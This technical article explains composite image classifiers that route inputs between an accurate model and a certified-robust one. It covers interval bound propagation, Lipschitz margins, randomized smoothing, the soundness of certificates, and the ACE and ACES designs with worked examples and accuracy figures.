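# Composite classifiers that combine an accurate model with a certified one

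## Certified robustness and its cost in accuracy

A composite classifier is a machine-learning system that answers each input with one of two or more models, or with a mixture of them. Researchers build them mainly for image recognition, because a single neural network rarely has both high accuracy on ordinary inputs and a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot change its answer. The composite combines an accurate model that lacks such a proof with a certified model that has one but makes more mistakes.

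Researchers want proofs of robustness because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the classifier gets them wrong. Two research groups described them independently in 2013 and 2014, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified models. Adversarial examples rarely occur by chance, but a search can find them with little computation.

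The best-known countermeasure is adversarial training, which attacks the network as it learns and teaches it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. This helps against the attacks people have tried but doesn't guarantee robustness against new ones. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the standard gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, failed to change a seemingly robust network's classification of a handwritten eight. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

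### Perturbation balls, local robustness and soundness

A proof of robustness to small changes needs a definition of "small". An image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A norm measures the size of a change δ to that list. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 steps to one pixel, or of 25 steps to each of 100 pixels.

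The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A classifier F is locally robust at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the ball.

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one x. It holds against any attacker who stays inside the ball, regardless of their computing power or inside knowledge. It doesn't cover larger changes, including those that look small but are large in the chosen norm, such as a slight rotation of the picture. Converting a certificate from one norm to another also weakens it considerably. An ℓ2 ball of radius r contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only r/√d. For a 32-by-32 colour image, d is 3,072, so an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255.

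Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice the worst-case running time grows very quickly with network size. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used 1,311 hours of computation to verify the models from one training method on one set of small images, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. Most certifiers therefore use a faster, conservative method that either proves robustness at x or gives up, sometimes even where the classifier is robust.

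Issuing a false certificate is the serious error. A certifier is sound if, whenever it issues a certificate at an input, the answer is constant in the ball around that input. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the input that breaks a certificate need not have a certificate itself. If a system certifies "cat" at x and answers "dog" without a certificate at some x′ in the ball, the certificate at x is false. Composite classifiers run this risk because a different model may answer at x′. Mangal and colleagues found the flaw in cascades, which answer with the first model whose certificate succeeds.

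### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. If a layer computes Wz + b and its input ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its output ranges have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For an increasing function such as the ReLU, max(0, z), IBP applies the function to both ends of the range.

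If a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.4) on inputs within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 around (0.6, 0.4), the sum inside the max has a midpoint of 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.4 and a half-width of (2 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.5. The sum lies between −0.1 and 0.9, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.9.

The range is exact for this single neuron, but it can become too wide when a later layer combines neurons that depend on the same inputs. For example, if the next layer subtracts an identical copy of the neuron from the original, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and returns the range −0.9 to 0.9. This excess width accumulates over many layers.

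At the output, each class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest possible score of the winning class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no input in the ball can change the answer, and the certifier issues a certificate. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On an ordinary network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything, so Gowal and colleagues put the bounds into the training objective, and the network learned weights that keep the ranges narrow. This approach is called certified training. Many later methods mix bounds with adversarial examples during training and then use a slower, more precise verifier on the finished network.

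### Lipschitz margin bounds

A function f is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖. When the sign of a single score f(x) decides between two classes, this bound gives a robustness certificate. The score must change by |f(x)| to reach zero, so no input change shorter than |f(x)|/L can flip the prediction. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this form of certificate in *LipNeXt*, a design that extends Lipschitz certification to networks with more than a billion parameters.

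With more classes, what counts is the margin M(x), the gap between the highest score and the next. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give the ℓ2 radius as

M(x) / (√2 · L).

The factor of √2 arises because an attacker can lower the top score and raise another at the same time. If the vector of scores moves by a distance s, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2·s. A network with L = 1 whose two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.4 has a margin of 0.7, so its certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49.

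L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid upper bound, but often a loose one. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that this bound was about 40 times too large, which makes the certified radius about 40 times too small. Designers therefore build every layer so that its constant is at most 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. Without this constraint, even a large margin can fall to zero within a short distance. In a plot by Brau and colleagues for one test image, the margin of an unconstrained network falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

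These theorems assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed certifier is a program with rounding errors and shortcuts. Brau and colleagues describe a widely used numerical method that approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. Stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. They also report that other researchers exploited flaws in the reference code of one Lipschitz method, which certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius within which adversarial examples were common.

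### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does not require knowledge of the network's internal structure, because it certifies a new classifier built around the network. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate is added to the input.

Suppose that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and that p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then returns A at every input closer to x, in the ℓ2 norm, than

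R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16.

The proof considers the worst case for the base classifier f. When an attacker shifts x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all base classifiers that return A with probability p on the original cloud, the one that returns A least often on the shifted cloud has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. It returns A on the shifted cloud with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). No larger radius is provable from p alone, because beyond that radius the worst-case classifier no longer returns A more than half the time. Equivalently, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the input.

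For a neural network nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of x through f and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how often f returns A.
3. Compute from the count a lower confidence bound p that exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α = 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no class.

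The certificate is probabilistic because each run has a chance, of at most one in a thousand, of returning a false radius. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, since p stays below 1 even if all 100,000 copies agree. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds in 2019.

A procedure that takes less compute returns only the class and abstains when the counts for the top two classes are too close. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions because the theorem covers the ideal classifier g, not the sampling procedure. A change slightly smaller than R can bring g's top two classes almost level, so that the procedure abstains most of the time even though g's answer has not changed.

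### What the accuracy figures measure

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, the quantity of interest, because every correctly classified input with a sound certificate is robust. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound because other attacks might succeed where those tried failed.

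The gap between the bounds depends on the training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each pair, the first network had only adversarial training, and the second learned from the first and from interval bounds.

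| ℓ∞ radius | Training | Natural | Empirical robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, the certified network's true robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%. The adversarially trained network's is between roughly zero and 72.41%, so it may well be the more robust of the two. Its lower bound comes from a test on ten images, in which the verifier could not settle any image within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. Published figures of this kind also tend to be too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate data instead, every method they compared did worse on CIFAR-10.

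A certified answer can still be wrong. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is constant in the ball, so a classifier that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust at any radius. Certified accuracy can exclude wrong answers only because test images have labels. A deployed system has no labels, and if its certified answer at x is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

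### The loss of accuracy and the composite idea

Certified models lose natural accuracy partly because some of the evidence that makes a classifier accurate is fragile. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of data with one robust feature and many weak ones. For instance, 1,000 independent measurements might each average +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Any single measurement is nearly useless, but their mean separates the classes with about 99.9% accuracy. An attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.2 reverses that mean, so a classifier that is robust at this radius cannot rely on these measurements and is less accurate without them. The certification methods lower accuracy further. Training on interval bounds favours functions that keep the intervals narrow, a Lipschitz limit caps how sharply scores can change between similar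 images, and smoothing requires correct answers under heavy noise. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, natural accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as the noise rose from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.0. Training has improved since, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still finds a significant loss in standard performance, and Kaulen and colleagues find that progress in IBP-based training has stalled at larger radii.

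Replacing an accurate model with a certified one lowers accuracy even on inputs that no attacker has altered. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) reports natural accuracy on ImageNet of 83.4% for an accurate model and 57.2% for a smoothed model, which certifies correct answers for 42.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. Part of this 26-point gap arises because the smoothed model uses a smaller network. A composite classifier aims to keep most of the accurate model's accuracy and still certify answers where a proof is possible.

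Composite classifiers have three main designs. In routing, a selector sends each input to one of the two models; ACE and ACES certify the selector as well. In mixing, the system takes a weighted combination of both models' outputs and returns the class with the highest score. In abstaining, the system returns no class when it cannot prove its answer, and may pass the input to a person.

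## What can be guaranteed when either of two models may answer

Of these designs, routing is the simplest to analyse, because only one model answers each input. Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined an existing accurate network with a smaller certified one and let a selector choose between them for each image. On CIFAR-10, their composite had a natural accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. With a selector S, a certified model C and an accurate model A, the composite F is

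F(x) = S(x)·C(x) + (1 − S(x))·A(x).

C(x) and A(x) are class numbers, and S(x) is either 1 or 0, so the formula always selects one of the two answers. The composite returns C(x) if S(x) = 1 and A(x) if S(x) = 0.

A certificate for F must account for the choices of the selector S as well as the outputs of C and A. Let B be the perturbation ball of radius ε around x. F is constant on B exactly when there is one class that C returns at every point in B where S selects C, and that A returns at every point in B where S selects A. Checking this directly is hard because S can divide B into complicated regions. Certifiers therefore examine S, C and A separately and combine the results.

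### Three sufficient conditions

Any one of the following conditions proves that F is constant on B:

1. S returns 1 everywhere in B, and C has a certificate at x. Then F(x′) = C(x′) = C(x) = F(x) for every x′ in B.
2. S returns 0 everywhere in B, and A has a certificate at x. Then F(x′) = A(x′) = A(x) = F(x) for every x′ in B.
3. C and A both have certificates at x, and C(x) = A(x). Then both models return this class at every x′ in B, so F returns it too, whatever S does.

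All three work by finding a set of models that the selector S must choose from everywhere in the ball, and proving that every model in the set returns the same class throughout the ball. The set can be C alone, A alone, or both. If S provably stays with one model, only that model needs a certificate. If S might switch, both models need certificates, and the certificates must be for the same class. No other combination of separate certificates is enough.

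When the certificates have different radii, the composite's radius is the smallest one used in the proof. For example, if S provably chooses C within a distance of 0.3 and C's answer is constant within 0.8, the composite's answer is constant within 0.3. If A were also certified to return the same class within 0.5, the proof could use the agreement between A and C instead of the selector, and the composite's radius would rise to 0.5. Horváth and colleagues apply the minimum rule to S and C in ACES, where both radii come from randomized smoothing and each estimate gets half of the permitted error probability.

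When the selector's choice in ACES is too close to call but C and A return the same class at x, ACES can return that class with a radius of zero. The radius is zero because agreement at x alone does not guarantee anything about the rest of the ball.

In practice, A almost never has a certificate, because it is usually a large network that was not trained to have tight bounds. eth-sri's *ACE*, the published code for the design of Mueller and colleagues, tries to certify A by default, but its instructions recommend turning this step off because it is "usually neither feasible nor successful". The position paper *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) reports that, on a small adversarially trained network, leading verifiers could take up to five minutes per image and even then reached a result for at most 80% of the images. A routed composite's guarantee therefore depends almost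 entirely on proving that the selector keeps choosing C and that C's answer stays the same.

### Why a certificate for C is not enough

Even when C answers, its certificate does not necessarily hold for the composite. In a one-dimensional example, every input is a single number, C always returns "cat", and A always returns "dog". S returns 1 for inputs up to 0.55 and 0 for inputs above it.

At x = 0.50, S chooses C and the composite returns "cat". C has a valid certificate of any radius there, including 0.1. If an attacker moves the input to 0.56, C would still return "cat", but S returns 0, so A answers and the composite returns "dog". The composite therefore has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.06, although neither model has one anywhere. At 0.50, the composite can be certified only to a radius of 0.05, the distance within which S provably chooses C.

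We should expect disagreements like this in real composites. Routing an image to A instead of C can improve accuracy only if the two models disagree on it, so a useful selector has many such images on A's side of its boundary. An attacker who pushes an image across that boundary may not need to fool either model. The proof by Mangal and colleagues that cascades are unsound has the same structure, except that which model answers depends on whether certification succeeds.

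Large mixture-of-experts language models contain many switches of this kind. In some layers, a router sends each token, a word or piece of a word, to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested certificates that ignore this routing. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, standard attacks found counterexamples to more than 30% of the certificates. Wang and colleagues attribute this to changes of route. They instead prove first that the router stays within a pool of experts, and then that when the network is restricted to this pool, its answer does not change.

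Changes of route probably do not fully explain the failures. The certificates came from smoothing methods, whose theorems hold for any base classifier, including one that contains a router. A change of route therefore cannot break a correctly computed certificate if the attack and the certificate concern the same smoothed classifier. The failures suggest another mismatch, perhaps between the smoothed vote that the theorem covers and the model that the attacks targeted.

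The black-box property also makes it possible to certify a composite without certifying its selector, by smoothing F as a whole. The certificate then applies to the majority vote of F over noisy copies of the input, not to F itself. In that vote, A would have to classify noisy images, which a network trained on clean photographs does badly, so the composite would lose much of the accuracy that A was included to provide. ACES avoids this loss by giving A the clean image, and therefore has to certify the selector.

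### Constancy and reliability

A certificate can give two guarantees, which people often confuse. Let x be the original image and x′ the image the system receives, which an attacker may have changed by at most ε. Which guarantee holds depends on whether the certifier runs on x or x′.

A certificate for F at x guarantees constancy, which means that no attacker can change the composite's answer by moving x within the ball. Developers can check this before deployment on unaltered test images. The certified accuracy on these images is a lower bound on the accuracy under attack, but the bound depends on the true labels as well as the classifier.

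*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* proves the bound assuming that an image's true label is constant in the ball around it and that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. If a change of size ε could turn a real "3" into a real "8", a classifier that kept answering "3" would be robust but wrong about the changed image.

A user who receives only x′ cannot check constancy, because the check requires a certificate at x. The user may know that the system classifies at least 30% of images correctly under any attack within ε, but not whether this image is one of them.

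Reliability comes from a certificate at x′. Suppose that C has a certificate of radius ε there, and that the system attaches a flag to its answer to show this. Since ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, the original x lies in the ball around x′, and therefore

C(x′) = C(x).

The flagged answer is the one that C would have given for the unmodified image. The user can know this without knowing x, its label, or anything about the attack except its maximum size. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) already used this argument to build a detector. The detector raises an alarm whenever the proof fails, so it catches every adversarial example within the norm bound but also raises some false alarms.

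Reliability has its own assumption that the user can't verify from x′, which is that the attacker moved the image by at most ε. The certifier also has to run on every incoming image. Lipschitz certificates suit this well because, as Brau and colleagues point out, one forward pass produces both the answer and its radius. Randomized smoothing is usually too slow.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) notes that certifiers are conservative, so an answer without a flag may still be robust.

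An attacker can also remove a flag without changing the answer. A certificate of radius ε at x guarantees the same answer at x′, but the ball around x′ reaches points up to 2ε from x, where the answer may differ. The certificate at x needs a radius of 2ε to guarantee that x′ keeps the flag. For both Lipschitz margins and smoothing, the certified radius falls by at most the distance the input moves. For example, an image with a radius of 0.49 keeps at least 0.29 after a change of 0.2.

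Horváth and colleagues report that one ACES configuration answered 32.6% of ImageNet test images correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5, and 28.2% with a radius of at least 1.0. Against an attacker limited to 0.5, the answer is therefore guaranteed to stay correct for 32.6% of the images. Leaving sampling error aside, only 28.2% are also guaranteed to keep a flag of radius 0.5.

The flag guarantees only that C(x′) = C(x). An attacker may still have changed the composite's answer, because the composite may have used A on the original. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the original is 0.56, for which the composite uses A and returns "dog". An attacker moves it to 0.50, where S chooses C, which returns "cat" with a valid certificate of radius 0.1. The certificate is valid because C would also have returned "cat" for the original, but the attacker has changed the composite's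 answer from "dog" to "cat".

The flag has this stronger meaning only if the certificate at x′ covers the whole composite, including S. If it does, F is constant on the ball around x′, which contains x, so F(x′) = F(x). In the example, S keeps selecting C only within 0.05 of the received input, so a composite certifier checking a radius of 0.06 would correctly withhold the flag.

**Whether the certifier is correct.** Reliability requires the certifier to be sound at inputs that the attacker chooses, but tests of constancy run it only on the developer's own images. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports a bug that such tests would probably miss. The Lipschitz reference code that issued false certificates for handwritten digits also certified any output in which all classes had equal scores. Ordinary images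 hardly ever produce such a tie, but an attacker who knew the network's weights could search for an input that gave every class a score of zero, and the code would certify it at any radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and used a program verifier to prove its code sound. Even without bugs, each certificate from smoothing has a small chance of being false, so an attacker who can submit many thousands of inputs may obtain a few false ones.

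### An example with 1,000 images

The following invented numbers describe a routed composite on 1,000 unmodified test images. "Robustly" means that S provably selects C throughout the ball of radius ε. A has no certificates.

| Selector's choice | Images | Correct and certified | Correct, not certified | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, robustly | 350 | 300 | 30 | 20 |
| C, not robustly | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
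| A | 600 | 0 | 560 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 630 | 70 |

The composite classifies 930 images correctly, so its natural accuracy is 93.0%. Its certified accuracy is 30.0%. The 40 correct answers in the second row do not count towards certified accuracy, even if C has a certificate for each, because S might send an altered version of the image to A.

No attacker within ε can make the composite misclassify any of the 300 certified images. For the other 700, the proof sets no limit on what the attacker can do:

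- On the 30 images in the first row, the attacker cannot change the route but may find a change that makes C answer wrongly.
- On the 40 in the second row, the attacker can try to fool C or to switch the image to A.
- On the 560 that A classifies correctly, the attacker can attack A directly, which is usually easy if A had only standard training. Another way is to push the image over to C, which may get it wrong without any further interference.
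- The remaining 70 answers are wrong already.

The composite's accuracy under the strongest possible attack therefore lies between 30.0% and 93.0% on these images. If A had adversarial training, many of its 560 correct answers might survive in practice, but this is not guaranteed. The lower limit is also subject to sampling error for new images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 300 successes in 1,000 independent test images imply, with 95% confidence, a certified accuracy of at least 26.1% on the whole population.

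If the composite flags only answers with a certificate for both S and C, then without an attack it flags the 300 correct answers and at most the 20 wrong ones in the first row, so at least 93.75% of the flagged answers are correct. This percentage is not guaranteed under attack, because the attacker can remove flags from correct answers whose radius is below 2ε.

The guarantee still limits the number of wrong flagged answers. If an answer is wrong and its flag covers the whole composite, then S also chose C on the original image, and the composite gave the same wrong answer there. Only 30 images fit this description, the 20 in the first row and the 10 in the second.

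With flags that cover C alone, the limit is much weaker. Suppose C alone would classify 700 of the 1,000 images correctly. It is then wrong on 300, and S sends 270 of those to A. An attacker might cause S to send any of these 270 to C instead, producing a wrong answer with a valid certificate for C. Without an attack, A classifies at least 230 of these 270 correctly.

### Why the certified accuracy cannot exceed that of C

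If A has no certificates, a proof for the composite can use neither A's constancy nor its agreement with C. The only remaining way to certify an answer at x is to prove that S chooses C throughout the ball and that C's answer is constant there. Every correct and certified answer of the composite is therefore also a correct and certified answer of C. At any positive radius,

certified accuracy of F ≤ certified accuracy of C.

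The two are equal only if S robustly chooses C on every image that C classifies correctly with a certificate. In the invented example, if C alone had 450 such images, S would have failed to robustly choose C on 150 of them.

The ImageNet results of Horváth and colleagues follow this pattern. C alone had a certified accuracy of 42.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and a natural accuracy of 57.2%. With a selector that robustly sent 62.8% of the images to C, certified accuracy fell to 39.2% and natural accuracy rose to 68.8%. When the selector robustly sent only 31.8% to C, certified accuracy was 28.2% and natural accuracy was 80.0%. The first 3.0-point loss in certified accuracy therefore came with an 11.6-point gain in natural accuracy, while the next 11.0-point loss came with a gain of only 11.2 points.

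The inequality limits only what one can prove about the composite's robustness. The composite's true robust accuracy may be higher than C's if an adversarially trained A withstands every attack on images that C gets wrong.

The limit does not apply to combinations of several certified models either. Mangal and colleagues give a hypothetical example with three classifiers that each have correct and certified answers on 50 of 100 images. Two of the three succeed on each of the first 75 images, so a majority vote can certify all 75. In a composite of one certified and one uncertifiable model, only C provides certificates, so a better selector can only reduce the number of C's certified answers that the composite loses.

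## Selectors that are themselves certified: ACE and ACES

A good selector sends an image to the certified model C when C can classify and certify it. Its choice must also be provably constant in the perturbation ball. A selector that reacts to fine details may predict C's successes better, but it is harder to certify. In ACE, Mueller and colleagues use certified training for the selector as well. ACES, by Horváth and colleagues, uses randomized smoothing instead, which makes the design practical for ImageNet.

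### The parts of ACE and their training

Mueller and colleagues do not retrain the accurate model A, and they keep C small because deterministic bounds tend to be too wide on large networks. The code eth-sri published also lets C work on a smaller copy of the image. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, changing each colour value in the full image by at most ε changes each value in the copy by at most ε, so an ℓ∞ certificate for the copy also holds for the full image.

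The selector S is a network trained to predict how hard an image is to certify. Running the certifier on C and using C whenever the proof succeeds would produce fewer mistakes, but it would make the system a cascade, with the flaw that Mangal and colleagues found. S is an ordinary function of the image, so a certifier can bound its output as it would for any other network.

ACE can use either of two selectors:

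- A selection network is a separate classifier that gives each image a single score. S returns 1 if the score exceeds a threshold.
- An entropy selector uses the entropy of C's output, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that C assigns to class k. S returns 1 if H is at most a threshold θ. With ten classes, H is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 10, about 2.30, when all classes have equal shares.

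To build an ACE model from scratch, eth-sri recommends this order:

1. Train A. The instructions use adversarial training here, so A may withstand many attacks even though it has no certificates.
2. Train C with a certified training method.
3. For a selection network, copy C's weights into S and then train S on the selection task. For an entropy selector, train C further with an extra entropy term in the loss, typically with a weight of 0.5.

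Copying C's weights probably helps because certified training has already made their bounds narrow. An optional setting retrains only the last layer of S. The entropy selector needs no additional network, but the third step changes C, so the same weights must then serve both classification and selection.

### Bounding the selector's output

A selection network's choice of C is certified if the lowest possible score in the ball provably exceeds the threshold. The code supports several bounding methods, each with a matching form of training. The simplest is IBP, which uses the interval bounds that Gowal and colleagues built into training. Its training loss is a weighted average of the natural loss on the unmodified image and the worst-case loss from the bounds. Training starts with all the weight on the natural loss and gradually shifts part of it to the worst-case loss, while the radius grows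 to its final value.

COLT, short for convex layerwise adversarial training, trains the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it computes a region containing every value the layer can output for inputs in the ball. It then searches this region for the point on which the remaining layers perform worst, and trains them on that point.

The region is a zonotope, which describes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Several neurons can share an unknown, so the bounds can reflect that these neurons depend on the same inputs, which interval bounds cannot do.

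The neuron from the earlier IBP example computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.4) on inputs within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.4). As a zonotope, the sum inside the max is

z = 0.4 + 0.2e₁ − 0.3e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1. Its range is −0.1 to 0.9, the same as with intervals. For any z in this range, max(0, z) lies between 0.9z and 0.9z + 0.09. The certifier can therefore write the output as 0.9z + 0.045 + 0.045e₃, with a new unknown e₃ for the error. If the next layer subtracts an identical copy of the neuron, the two 0.9z terms cancel and only the two error terms remain. The resulting range is −0.09 to 0.09, a tenth as wide as the −0.9 to 0.9 that intervals give.

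The error term is needed only because z can be either positive or negative. COLT training therefore includes a loss term that penalizes neurons whose z can change sign within the ball.

For an entropy selector, the certifier must turn ranges for C's class scores into an upper limit on H. One sound way is to start from the lowest possible probability of the top class. Suppose there are ten classes, the top class scores at least 6 everywhere in the ball, and every other class scores at most 1. The top class then has a probability of at least 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁵), or 0.943. The entropy is greatest when the other nine classes share the remaining 0.057 equally, which gives 0.345. This is below a threshold of θ = 0.4, so S provably chooses C throughout the ball.

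### Measuring ACE under attack

On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, ACE has a natural accuracy of 90.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.5%. The difference consists of inputs that ACE classifies correctly but without a proof of robustness. Measuring how many of these answers would withstand an attack requires a separate evaluation, which is harder than it looks.

The code can evaluate A separately from S and C and then combine the results image by image. This gives exactly the same natural and certified accuracy as a joint evaluation, since both depend only on each part's answer and certificate at the same image. Accuracy under attack may differ, because breaking the composite through A requires a single x′ at which S chooses A and A is wrong. Separate attacks may find one altered image that makes S choose A and a different one that A misclassifies.

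For example, suppose the ball is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. S chooses A only above 0.55, A is wrong only below 0.45, and C is right everywhere, so the composite is right on the whole interval. An attacker can still make S choose A with one input and fool A with another. An evaluation that attacks S and A separately and combines the results wrongly counts the image as one on which the composite can be fooled.

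The code reports two approximations of this kind. One treats A as reachable if an attack on S caused a switch to it. The other, more pessimistic approximation treats A as reachable unless the certifier ruled out a switch. According to eth-sri, both typically underestimate the empirical robust accuracy considerably. Neither is a guarantee, because both depend on an attack on A, and a stronger attack might succeed where that one failed.

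### How ACES certifies an answer

Deterministic certification restricts ACE to fairly small certified networks. Horváth and colleagues removed this restriction by replacing C and S in the routing formula with their smoothed versions, C̄ and S̄. The accurate model A runs once, on the clean image.

Most of the experiments use an entropy selector, which takes logarithms to base m, the number of classes, so that the entropy lies between 0 and 1. S̄ chooses C when more than half of the noisy copies have an entropy of at most θ. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.10, so a threshold of 0.1 selects images for which C's output is no more spread out than that on most noisy copies.

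Their certification algorithm, CERTIFY, has the following steps. In the experiments, n₀ was 100, n was 100,000 and α was 0.001.

1. Run n₀ noisy copies of x through S and take the more frequent choice, ŝ, as a guess. Run n₀ noisy copies through C and take the most frequent class, ĉ.
2. Run n new noisy copies through S and count how often it returns ŝ. Run n new noisy copies through C and count how often it returns ĉ.
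3. Compute a lower confidence bound p_S on the probability that S returns ŝ, and a lower confidence bound p_C on the probability that C returns ĉ. Each has confidence 1 − α/2.
4. Let p be the smaller of p_S and p_C.
5. If ŝ = 1 and p > ½, return ĉ with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).
6. Otherwise, if ŝ = 0 and p_S ≥ ½, return A(x) with a radius of 0.
7. Otherwise, if ĉ = A(x) and p_C ≥ ½, return ĉ with a radius of 0.
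8. Otherwise, abstain.

Separate rounds of sampling prevent bias. If the same copies supplied both the guess and the count, a class that happened to be frequent in the sample would look more probable than it is.

Each bound has confidence 1 − α/2 because both must hold at once. The chance that at least one is false is then at most α/2 + α/2 = α. This is true even if S and C receive the same noisy copies, so an entropy selector can reuse the outputs C has already produced, without extra network runs.

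The stricter confidence level reduces certified radii only slightly. When all 100,000 copies agree, the largest possible radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. For one smoothed ImageNet model with σ = 0.5, Horváth and colleagues found that the average certified radius fell from 0.806 to 0.800 when the model classified every image as part of ACES instead of alone.

Suppose σ = 0.5, S chooses C, and the bounds are p_S = 0.99 and p_C = 0.95. The selector's radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, and the class's radius is 0.5 × 1.645 = 0.82. CERTIFY returns the class with the smaller radius, 0.82. For perturbations of size between 0.82 and 1.16, S̄ still provably chooses C, but C̄ might return another class. If p_S were only 0.60, the selector's radius, and therefore the composite's, would be 0.13, however stable C's prediction was.

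The selector is undecided only when its votes are almost tied. With 100,000 copies, p_S exceeds one half once about 50,520 agree. If only 50,200 agree, the algorithm moves to the seventh step, which returns a class only if C and A agree on it.

CERTIFY also abstains if S clearly chooses C but C's votes are too divided for p_C to exceed one half. Using A's answer instead would make the route depend on whether C's certification succeeded, which is the flaw in a cascade. Abstaining avoids this flaw but means CERTIFY returns fewer answers.

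Horváth and colleagues prove that, if CERTIFY returns a class, with probability at least 1 − α the composite F returns that class everywhere within the stated radius. As with ordinary smoothing, an attacker inside the radius may still cause an abstention. In the composite, the attacker can do this by bringing the votes of S or C close to a tie.

### ImageNet results as the threshold changes

Horváth and colleagues tested ACES on 500 ImageNet images, every hundredth image in the test set. A was EfficientNet-B7, a large standard network, and C was a smaller ResNet-50 that they trained under noise with σ = 0.5. Raising θ moves images from A to C. In the table, "sent to C" is the share of images for which S̄ chooses C with statistical confidence, and "robustly sent" is the share for which it provably does so throughout an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. All figures except θ are percentages.

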